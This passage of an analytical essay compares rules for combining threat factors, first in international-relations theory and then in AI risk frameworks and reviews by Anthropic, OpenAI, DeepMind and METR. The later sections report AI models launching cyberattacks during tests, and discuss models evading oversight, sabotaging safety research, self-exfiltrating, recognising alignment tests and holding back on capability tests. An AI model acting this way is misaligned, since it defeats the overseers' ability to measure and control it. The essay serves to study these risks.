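| Z | 15% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Between the two years, Z's foreign policy moves closer to the country's own, and Y revives an old border quarrel.

In year 1, X and Z pass the filters because their S scores are below 0.775, and the threat is 6 + 15, or 21 percent of world power. In year 2, Z drops out and the threat falls by 71 percent, to 6 percent of world power. This is far more than Leeds and Savun required to count a threat as having declined.

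Measured by the combined probability of a fatal dispute, the country is 72 percent more threatened in year 2 than in year 1, although it is 71 percent safer by the first index. The combined probability is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.995), or 6.4 percent, in year 1 and 1 − (0.98 × 0.91 × 0.998), or 11 percent, in year 2.

They also differ on which opponent is the most threatening in year 1. Z contributes most to the first index, while Y is the most likely to start a fight. Y adds nothing to the first index, even after the quarrel over the border, because its foreign policy is just similar enough to count as friendly.

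The filter-and-sum index measures how much power unfriendly states have, but not how likely they are to use it. The dispute probability ignores how bad the dispute would be, so a border skirmish with Y counts as much as a war with Z. Multiplying each opponent's probability by its power and adding the results would use both measures. The total then rises by a third between the two years, because the greater risk from Y outweighs the smaller one from Z. This formula is close to Singer's product of capability and intent, with the dispute probability standing in for intent.

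### Rules read into Walt

Some scholars write as though Walt had stated a similar rule. Campbell correctly reports that Walt made threat a function of four sources, but adds that each is essential. Campbell calls hostility without the means to act on it a "toothless bite". If every source is essential, a state that lacks any one of them poses no threat, so the rule must be a product or a set of gates rather than a weighted sum.

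Other political scientists summarise Walt as saying that a threat arises only when a gap in power coincides with hostile intent. This makes both conditions necessary, much like the version in the Taipei Times. It leaves out proximity and adds a condition about relative power that is not on Walt's list. A state could fear a weaker neighbour that is hostile and well prepared for a surprise attack, as Israel feared several of its neighbours in the 1960s and 1970s.

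These rules are sensible, and either may predict alliances better than an unspecified function. But each should be judged on its own predictions. If a two-gate rule succeeds in a statistical test, that is evidence for the two-gate rule, and someone who believes in a weighted sum can't count it as support for Walt's theory. If the rule fails, the fault could lie in the four sources or in the way the rule combines them.

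### When more power brings less resistance

In all the formulas so far that include a state's power, gaining power makes a hostile state more threatening or leaves the threat unchanged. Davide Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, examined how a state's power affects its own security. He defined security as a state's probability of survival, and power as its capabilities relative to other states'.

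Fiammenghi argues that as a state's power grows, its security rises, falls and then rises again. While the state is weak, growth helps it deter rivals and attract allies. Past a certain point, further growth alarms other states, so its allies defect and its opponents mobilise. If it keeps growing, it eventually becomes so strong that no coalition could defeat it, and the others bandwagon. Fiammenghi took the first two stages from Waltz's remark that both excessive weakness and excessive strength can invite trouble, and added the third himself.

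The curve is consistent with the idea that more power is more frightening, since a frightening state may also be too strong to oppose. But it creates a problem for estimating the weight of power from observed alliances. The estimated weight would be positive among states on the falling part of the curve, where more power would go with more balancing, and negative among states near the top, where more power would go with less balancing. A single weight fitted to all of them could come out near zero.

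An analyst also has to place the curve's two turning points beforehand, or the curve can explain any outcome. If states balance against a rising power, the analyst can say it is in the second stage, and if they don't, that it is in the first or third. Placing the points by power alone may be difficult, because Fiammenghi also considers that a dominant state might keep its opponents from balancing against it by giving them benefits. American protection of Europe and Japan could have had that effect, in which case a less generous state with the same power might have faced a coalition.

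### Hostility in the news

Researchers have recently tried to measure hostility more directly, using news reports instead of alliances. *Polyscene* (2026), a project on scenario planning, classifies relations between six countries using a database of events extracted automatically from world news. Each event has a score from −10 (conflict) to +10 (cooperation). A pair of states is in conflict if both use force against each other at least 280 times in a week. Otherwise, its category depends on the week's average score. The pair is hostile if the average is −0.5 or lower, tense if it is above −0.5 but no higher than 1.25, and cooperative if it is at least 1.40. Pairs with averages between 1.25 and 1.40 are neutral, as are pairs with too few events.

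The threshold for conflict is high because the automatic coding is noisy. In one week of 2020, the data contained 77 uses of force between China and the United States, 38 in one direction and 39 in the other, although the two were not at war. The researchers set the cutoffs using eight pairs whose relations were clear, and the method still got one of them wrong. It classified India and China as neutral because talks dominated the news that week, in a year when their soldiers had killed each other in the Himalayas. An average is a compensatory rule, so enough diplomacy can cancel out a deadly clash, even when the clash prompted the diplomacy.

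*Polyscene* measures only hostility, so it could replace the S score in a larger index. Its measure would change within days of an invasion or a threat against an ally, but it would also change after a week of successful summits, and states usually form alliances with a longer period in mind.

*The geopolitical threat index* drops the separate factors. It trains a model to recognise arguments in news text that distinguish threatening states from non-threatening ones, then applies that model to summaries from The New York Times from 1861 to 2017. The result tracks how threatening American elites considered other countries to be over time. It needs no weights because the people in the news have already weighed the factors. This is Walt's own method, carried out by machine, and it has the same limitation for forecasting.

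## Evidence on how leaders and publics weigh the factors

Estimating weights for a threat formula is worthwhile only if governments weigh aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions in much the same way from case to case. Researchers could then measure those weights and supply the rule Walt left out. If the weights change with every case, Walt was right not to fix them, and his theory will stay imprecise. But a stable rule can look unstable if researchers assume the wrong formula. For example, if governments multiply the factors, a researcher who assumes a weighted sum will find that the weight of power varies between cases.

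### Regime survival in the Gulf

In a 2003/04 article on alliances in the Persian Gulf, F. Gregory Gause III, an American scholar of the Middle East, argued for ranking hostile intentions above aggregate power. He was thinking especially of threats to a regime's stability at home, such as a foreign government urging a king's subjects to overthrow him. *Honoring F. Gregory Gause, III’s scholarship at an Age of Upheaval* (2026), an essay on the article and its influence, credits this logic of regime survival with explaining some seemingly counterintuitive choices by Jordan, Syria and Saudi Arabia between 1971 and 1991.

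Saudi Arabia fits the argument well. In the 1970s Iran had the strongest armed forces in the Gulf, and the Saudis cooperated with the Shah. After the 1979 revolution, Iran purged its officer corps and lost its American arms suppliers, but its new leaders denounced monarchy and appealed to Saudi Arabia's Shia minority. The Saudis then backed Iraq in its war with Iran. Iran was now weaker but more hostile, and just as close. If the Saudis found it more threatening than before, the rise in hostility must have outweighed the fall in power.

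Syria and Jordan are harder to interpret. Syria sided with Iran against Iraq, whose rulers came from a rival branch of Syria's own Baath party. Iran had roughly three times Iraq's population, so Syria was not simply opposing the larger state. But either hostility or proximity could explain its choice, because Syria bordered Iraq but not Iran. Jordan also bordered Iraq, yet supported it throughout the 1980s. That suggests intentions outweighed proximity, although Jordan also earned a lot from Iraqi trade through its port at Aqaba.

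In 1990 King Hussein of Jordan declined to join the coalition against Iraq. Many of his subjects admired Saddam Hussein, and joining might have endangered the throne. Regime survival explains his decision well, but the danger came from Jordanians, so no weighting of foreign states on Walt's four factors would have captured it. An argument from regime survival therefore both gives intentions more weight and widens the definition of threat to include anything that might bring down a ruler. This broader definition probably describes Gulf politics better, but it is harder to refute, which was Legro and Moravcsik's complaint about Walt.

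David Priess had already applied balance-of-threat theory to the region in a 1996 article on the founding of the Gulf Cooperation Council. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman set up the council in 1981. They had formed nothing like it in the 1970s, when Iran's forces were more formidable, so intentions again explain the timing better than power does. But the Iran–Iraq War, which started in September 1980, had brought fighting close to the six monarchies and kept Iraq too busy to insist on joining. The case therefore can't show whether Iran's revolution alone would have led them to form the council.

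Researchers who write case studies of alliances know whom each state joined before they decide which factor mattered most. An order of importance drawn from the Gulf between 1971 and 1991 therefore needs to be tested on other cases. Scholars have since used a similar emphasis on ideology and regime security to explain why Iran's neighbours formed no effective alliance against it as its position improved after the 2003 Iraq War, but they also knew the outcome. In a stricter test, researchers would identify in advance the foreign government that most endangers a particular ruler and predict that the ruler will oppose it even if another neighbour is much stronger.

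### Armies and navies

Walt's original puzzle was why rich countries allied with the United States instead of against it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that this is normal for a leading sea power. They found that over the last five centuries, states frequently balanced against the dominant power in Europe, but much less often against the dominant power at sea. As power in the global maritime system became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it. They attribute this to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

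No single weight for aggregate power could fit both patterns, because it would have to be positive for France under Louis XIV and zero or negative for Britain in the nineteenth century. But these states also differed on the other three sources of threat. France had a large army on its neighbours' borders and wanted some of their land, while Britain had a navy, a small army and a strong interest in trade. A single rule that multiplies the factors would make additional French power much more alarming than additional British power.

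Multiplying the factors still can't explain why states would seek out the leading sea power as an ally, just as it can't explain Western Europe's choice in the Cold War. Explaining this would require a separate rule for the value of allies, or Fiammenghi's idea that a state can become too strong to oppose.

Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that great powers systematically balanced against leading land powers that were approaching hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker ones. This resembles a gate on power and is further evidence that the level of threat matters as well as the ranking.

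Only a few states have led at sea, and they tended to be distant, commercial and short of soldiers at the same time. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of intentions from the effects of distance and offensive capability. The United States is a partial exception, because it kept a large army in West Germany for decades and its hosts still did not ally against it. This suggests that intentions matter, but it is only one case, and the hosts were more worried about the Soviet army to the east.

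### Do power and intentions add or interact?

Experimenters can use hypothetical countries to separate factors that usually occur together in history. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero 2007) reports three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States that tested the realist claim that threat depends on differences in power against the claim that a shared identity makes another group less threatening. People felt more threatened when their own side was militarily weak and less threatened when they shared an identity with the other side, supporting both claims. Shared identity also made them more willing to cooperate on economic policy.

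In two of the three experiments, power and identity interacted, so the effect of one depended on the other. Suppose people rate the threat from a country without a shared identity at 4 out of 10 when it is weaker than their own and at 7 when it is stronger. If the effects of power and identity add, strength should also raise the rating of a country with a shared identity by 3 points, perhaps from 2 to 5. If shared identity acted as a gate, that country's rating would stay at 2 however strong it was. A rise from 2 to 3 would be a milder interaction, in which shared identity weakens the effect of power without eliminating it.

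The two experiments that found an interaction are evidence against simply adding the factors together. They don't establish that power stops mattering altogether when the other side seems friendly, and the third experiment suggests the interaction may depend on the details of the set-up. Shared identity is also only a rough substitute for friendly intentions. For example, Syria and Iraq were bitter enemies even though both were Arab states ruled by Baathists.

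Later work casts doubt even on the basic idea that weakness makes people feel more threatened. In survey experiments in China and the United States, people who imagined leading a powerful country found a neighbour with a nuclear programme more threatening than did people who imagined leading a weaker one. In the Chinese survey, feeling powerful also strengthened the effect of existing beliefs about aggressive intentions. In 2020, members of the Russian elite who thought their country's power was rising were also more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threats.

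The proposed explanation is that power makes people rely more on gut feeling and less on careful attention to others. Both sets of results could be right, since weakness makes an attack more dangerous, while strength may make people quicker to suspect one. If so, a formula that represents power as the gap between two states would need to separate these effects, and it is unclear which would be stronger in a real government.

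### Varying six attributes at once

A conjoint experiment comes closer to estimating a full set of weights, because it varies several attributes of a country independently. In *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, Scholten and Zhirkov (2025) asked 985 American adults and 147 State Department employees which of two invented countries it would be more justified to attack. Each person made six choices. The countries varied at random in the reason for military action, political regime, main religion, military strength, and alliance and trade with the United States.

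With this design, researchers can estimate how much each attribute changes the chance that people pick a country, averaged over the other attributes. The effects below are in percentage points. They exclude the reason for the attack, whose effects are not directly comparable because it always came first on the screen and had three possible values.

| Change in the country | General public | State Department employees |
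|---|---|---|
| Ally instead of non-ally | −5.9 | −21.4 |
| Democracy instead of autocracy | −3.3 | −15.9 |
| High instead of low trade | −0.6 | −7.6 |
| Christian instead of Muslim | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Strong instead of weak military | +4.1 | −2.1 |

The effects of religion are indistinguishable from zero in both groups. So are the effects of trade among the public and of military strength among the State Department employees.

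The State Department employees and the public weigh the attributes differently. If the employees had the same priorities as the public and simply answered more consistently, all their effects would be larger by roughly the same proportion. Their effect for alliances is 3.6 times the public's, so their effect for a strong military should have been about +15, but it was −2.1.

The difference can reverse a ranking. For example, one country might be strong and trade heavily with the United States, while another is weak, trades little, and is otherwise the same. Based on the sum of the average effects, the public is about 3 points more likely to pick the strong country as the target, while State Department employees are about 10 points less likely to pick it.

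The public does not have a single set of weights either. Among college graduates, democracy lowered the chance of being picked by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 points among everyone else. People who scored low on ethnocentrism also gave democracy much more weight than people who scored high. The public's overall effect of −3.3 points averages across these groups, so it would change if the mix of respondents changed.

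These averages don't show whether military strength and friendliness add or interact. Half of the invented countries were American allies, so the average effect of a strong military would be 4.1 points if it raised the chance of being picked by 4.1 points for allies and non-allies alike, or if it added 8.2 points for non-allies and nothing for allies, as a gate would imply. A researcher can distinguish these cases by estimating the effect separately for allies and non-allies, but that takes many more answers. Scholten and Zhirkov note that they had too few State Department respondents to estimate interactions reliably.

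Respondents also judged whether an attack was justified, which is a different question from how threatening a country is. A country's strength may make it more dangerous both to leave alone and to bomb. The public's +4.1 could mean that the danger of leaving a strong country alone slightly outweighed the danger of bombing it, and the employees may have thought harder about retaliation. Alliance status raises a different problem, because it is what Walt wanted to explain. Respondents who spare an ally may be honouring a treaty without having judged the ally's intentions.

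A newer survey experiment has similar limits. In April 2025 researchers told people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Germany, the United States, Britain and Japan about another country's internal politics, defence posture and trade behaviour, then asked which trade, industrial and military measures their own government should take in response. Reciprocity was the main influence on the answers. This suggests that people in very different countries react strongly to conduct. But choosing a punishment in a survey is much easier than choosing an ally, because respondents don't have to keep a promise to fight or persuade a parliament to pay for it.

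### Three views of Moscow in one government

Governments have to infer another state's aims, whereas experimenters can tell respondents that a country is an ally or a democracy. Officials with access to the same reports can reach different conclusions. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments make these judgments in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She examined how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union and how Britain assessed Nazi Germany.

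She compared three explanations of how observers infer intentions. The first is that they look at costly actions, such as an invasion or a binding treaty. The second is that they look at changes in military strength. The third, her own theory of selective attention, is that leaders notice whatever fits their expectations or affects them personally, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are best at measuring. She found strong support for selective attention across the three cases and mixed support for the other two explanations.

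Under Carter, officials disagreed mainly over whether the Soviet Union was expansionist (determined to extend its power) or opportunistic (willing to take only easy gains). In early 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out the Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, concluded that Moscow had a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was exploiting "targets of opportunity". Carter became more suspicious but still considered the Soviets opportunistic.

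The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind, but Vance called the invasion an aberration and thought its main motive was defensive. Carter's reaction was partly personal. He believed that he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had come to understand each other at their Vienna summit six months earlier, and he took Brezhnev's justification for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence.

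Soviet military power was growing throughout this period. By 1980 or 1981 Soviet missiles could destroy about four fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. Yet none of the three men cited the build-up to explain his view of Soviet intentions. Brzezinski could have used it to support his case, but he left military capabilities out of the table of benign, neutral and malignant Soviet behaviour that he drew up for Carter in February 1978.

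The intelligence agencies, by contrast, reasoned mainly from Soviet military strength, although they disagreed about Soviet aims. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw opportunism, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services' agencies saw expansionism. The agencies that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. Yarhi-Milo attributes this focus on military strength to expertise, since agencies devote most of their effort to tracking weapons, which are easier to count than plans.

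If an analyst infers aggressive intentions from the number of Soviet missiles, adding up Walt's ratings counts the missiles twice, once as military strength and again as evidence of intentions. Narrower definitions of the four sources of threat would not prevent this, because the overlap comes from the analyst's reasoning. The same official weights would in practice give military strength more influence at the CIA than in Carter's White House.

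Brzezinski and Vance may still have agreed on how to weigh the factors, since two people can attach equal importance to intentions and disagree about what a government intends. Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not assess whether their judgments were correct. Her evidence shows how people judge intentions, but it does not compare the importance of intentions with that of proximity or power. All the observers she studied were in Western democracies and were judging non-democratic adversaries, because the records available elsewhere are not good enough.

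Researchers can't easily infer weights from policy, because policy reflects both the weight leaders give each factor and how they rate a country on it. In a weighted sum, intentions contribute 2 points whether they have a weight of 0.25 and a rating of 8 or a weight of 0.5 and a rating of 4. A researcher who sees only an official's overall judgment can't tell these cases apart, so weights that seem to differ between governments may be the same weights applied to different ratings. To separate weights from ratings, researchers would need officials to rate each factor and the overall threat on separate occasions, for many countries, before anyone knew which alliances would form.

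## How AI risk assessments combine their factors

Like Walt, people who assess the dangers of AI models must combine evidence about several factors into one judgment, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of these factors are capabilities, propensities or affordances. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as breaking into a computer when that is the easiest way to finish a task. An affordance is something it has the access and tools to do where it is deployed, such as reaching the internet.

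These factors match Walt's four sources of threat only loosely. Capability resembles aggregate power and offensive capability, propensity resembles aggressive intentions, and affordances, like proximity, affect what is within reach. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sorts its findings under means, motive and opportunity. These headings come from criminal investigation, where a suspect who lacks any of the three is usually ruled out, so they suggest that the factors act as gates, each necessary for a threat.

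It can be hard to tell which factor caused an incident. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The AI commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the tests had given the models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic found out only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the cause was a misconfiguration and not misaligned goals, but later walked this back. If the cause was the affordance, internet access, then removing it solves the problem. If the models tend to attack whatever keeps them from finishing a task, they will probably do it again the next time they have access.

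### Two European lists

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". In the text as of 27 July 2026, on which the European Commission's *Article 51* page is based, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model, even one below that figure, if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

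Annex XIII, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output
- results on capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
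- the number of registered end-users

The European Commission must take these criteria into account, but the annex gives them no weights or order of importance. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria", which the Commission makes. Like "taken together" in Walt's account of the Cold War, "overall" does not specify how to combine the factors.

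Replacing this judgment with an equal-weight sum would count some information twice. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Since any two of these figures determine the third, the first three criteria contain only two independent measurements, apart from data quality. Equal weights would still give them three sevenths of the total.

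Even dominance is hard to apply to this list, because the kinds of input and output have no natural order. A model that reads protein sequences can't be ranked against one that reads photographs until somebody decides which is more dangerous. The list also leaves out propensity, so a model that often deceives its users would get the same ratings as an honest one of the same size, ability and reach.

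The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does include propensity. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter lists capabilities, propensities and affordances among the sources of systemic risk. The propensities include seeking power and colluding with other AI systems, and the affordances include access to tools, the degree of human oversight and the number of users.

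Under the Code, a company estimates how probable and how severe each risk is. It may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words. It also defines risk tiers, and applies a safety margin when deciding whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and still put the same model in different tiers, because only one of them counts the model's tendency to ignore instructions.

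The Code contains no weights either, but it requires each company to describe and justify how it gets from tiers to a decision. This is more than Walt offered, since a company has to commit to a procedure in advance. However, a company could satisfy this requirement by describing who will meet to weigh the evidence.

### Capability as a gate

The companies' own frameworks mostly begin with capability. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework doesn't require these safeguards for a model below High, even if the model tends to behave badly.

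OpenAI considers a model's propensity after the gate. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. The argument that a model is safe enough can rest on evidence that it reliably follows instructions and human values, or on evidence that people and monitoring systems would catch it if it didn't. The framework does not specify how much good behaviour can make up for weak monitoring. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, a factor unrelated to how dangerous OpenAI's own model is.

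In August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model passed the higher threshold. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the model's development after internal tests found significant progress in agentic coding and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, notes that OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but that the model was still on track for a wide release. Because Astra passed the threshold, OpenAI had to stop and add protection, but whether the protected model was safe to release remained a matter of judgment.

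Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a similar structure. It sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Once a model reaches one, the company assesses holistically whether it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and its governance bodies decide. Even the part on misalignment, where a model works against the people in charge of it, starts from a capability, the ability to reason well enough to undermine human control.

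Starting with capability makes sense because companies can test whether a model writes working exploits more easily than they can establish what it would do with them. Intelligence agencies counted Soviet missiles for much the same reason. However, a capability gate would let through a model that behaves badly but is weak, as Libya was.

As published in July 2025, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, analyses risks by the environment in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm. Yellow lines give early warning and red lines mark intolerable risk. These lines divide models into a green zone for routine deployment, a yellow zone for controlled deployment and a red zone in which the developer should suspend work.

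The zone system specifies what follows from a rating more clearly than the Code's tiers do, and it allows different risks to have different ratings. In the first round of tests, most models were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, while none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. But, much like the Code's tiers, the system doesn't include a formula for trading off environment, threat source and capability.

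Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons shortly before its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. This may well produce better decisions than mechanically applying an outdated threshold, but it also means that an outsider who knows the threshold and the test results still can't be sure what the company will do.

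Crossing a gate may now have weaker consequences. According to criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic spells out how the parts of a risk fit together more fully than the others do. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July, the most capable of which were Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2. The report's section on misalignment covers models that deliberately cause catastrophic harm, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves to outside computers, but not honest mistakes or sloppy work.

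As Mowshowitz explains, the report divides misalignment into kinds that Anthropic already has reason to expect and severe kinds that nobody has found. An unknown kind is pervasive if it would show up across many situations, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The formula for the total is:

Risk = sum over the three kinds of (probability × harm if it occurs × share of harm that goes unmitigated)

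This is an aggregation rule, a sum of products, so a model that is certain to be misaligned adds nothing to the risk if it can do no harm or if safeguards stop all of it. But a danger from one kind of misalignment cannot be cancelled out by reassurance about another. The report's headline claims supply these ratings:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
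| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Nobody can multiply these entries without first turning the words into numbers. If "very unlikely" means one chance in 20 rather than one in 1,000, unknown pervasive misalignment contributes 50 times as much to the total. Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it is useful when nobody can measure the terms.

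An explicit rule for combining factors makes some disagreements easier to locate. Mowshowitz more or less accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. He rejects the claim that its harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated, because misalignment that has escaped detection has probably escaped mitigation too. If the unmitigated share is 90 percent instead of 40 percent, the contribution from that row of the table slightly more than doubles. Critics of Walt could not narrow a dispute this far, because his theory has no rule for combining its factors.

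The factors are not independent, though. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. This claim is about capability, but it also supports the ratings for the other factors. Anthropic infers that the models are not badly misaligned partly from not having seen them misbehave, and this inference works only if the models could not have hidden misbehavior. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did.

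Suppose, using invented numbers, that without covert capabilities there is a 1 percent chance of pervasive misalignment and 40 percent of its harm would go unmitigated, so the expected loss is 0.4 percent of the full harm. If the models do have covert capabilities, the chance rises to 10 percent and the unmitigated share to 90 percent, for an expected loss of 9 percent. If Anthropic is 95 percent sure of its first claim, that the models lack covert capabilities, the overall expected loss is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 9, or 0.83 percent. More than half of that comes from the 5 percent chance that the claim is wrong, so someone who looked only at the most likely ratings would miss most of the risk.

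According to Mowshowitz, the claims imply that the risk covered is very low, but Anthropic chose a rating of "low" because its uncertainty had increased. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the rating had been "very low" in February and that Anthropic attributed the rise to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating was sensible, but the size of the increase came from Anthropic's judgment rather than the formula.

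Anthropic also makes that judgment about itself. According to Mowshowitz, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the company's public mission, could have requested an external review of the report but had not done so. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are generally too high-level and imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. This is true of the ratings in the table, since an outsider who put the chance of pervasive misalignment at 2 percent could not tell from them whether Anthropic disagreed.

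### METR's review of the "low" rating

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

They were much more critical of the argument. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

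The review was fairly lightweight. The three reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the broader access the company later promised independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during its checks. They did not test the models again, so their agreement is an informed opinion about Anthropic's evidence.

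METR had often relied on models' limited capability before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the risk from Claude Opus 4 low partly because of what the model could not do, and partly because of experience with earlier models. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly with how well Anthropic thought its tests could detect misalignment in a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

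The clearest precedent is METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone. It accepted the claim because its own later tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field, indicated that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough.

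### How long a verdict lasts

Two assessors may both call a model's risk low, one because the model is well behaved and the other because it is weak, but their agreement covers only that model. Suppose both multiply three chances: that the model tends towards seriously harmful acts, that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and that safeguards would fail to stop it. The first assessor trusts the training and the safeguards, and puts the chances at 2, 50 and 10 percent. The second trusts neither but thinks the model is weak, and puts them at 20, 1 and 50 percent. Both get 0.1 percent. The table shows how changing one thing affects each assessor's figure.

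| Change | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The next model has a 50% chance of bringing off a catastrophe | 0.1% | 5% |
| New training makes the chance of a harmful tendency 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Safeguards stop working | 1% | 0.2% |

A more capable model multiplies the second assessor's figure by 50 but doesn't change the first's. METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic are closer to the second assessor's, so its conclusion is likely to stop holding as capabilities improve. Anthropic also relied on its models' limits, so the first assessor doesn't fully represent its reasoning.

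Such a verdict can go out of date quickly. If a model had 40 percent of the capability needed to cause a catastrophe, and new models doubled capability every four months, a "low" rating would hold for new models for a little over five months. If tests had understated the model's capability and the true figure was 60 percent, the rating would hold for just under three months. METR published its review 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's report applied, so in the second of these invented cases the verdict would already have been out of date for the newest models when the review came out.

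Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Both trends shorten the time during which anyone can rely on a model being too weak to be dangerous.

Something similar had already happened with automated research. In May, METR was satisfied that Opus 4.6, released in February, could not automate research. Anthropic's early warning threshold is AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. The company reported in August that its July models had not reached this threshold, though with less confidence than before. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

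Outsiders can't easily check who was right. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still be unsure.

A verdict based on propensity can become outdated for other reasons. A company can change a model's tendencies by retraining it, without making it more capable. Propensities might also change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report. Even if the model stays the same, old test results no longer support the verdict once researchers discover that the model recognised its alignment tests and behaved well because of them.

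This problem also partly affects judgments that a model has limited capability. A test shows only what a model did, so a model that deliberately held back would look weaker than it is. METR's confidence that the models were too weak therefore depends partly on the assumption that they tried.

If the risk is low because of safeguards, the verdict holds only until they fail or somebody gives the model access that they do not cover. Either can happen without a new model or further training. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff already used Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. Each additional system they connect it to could raise the risk the same day.

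## Choosing a rule for AI risk factors

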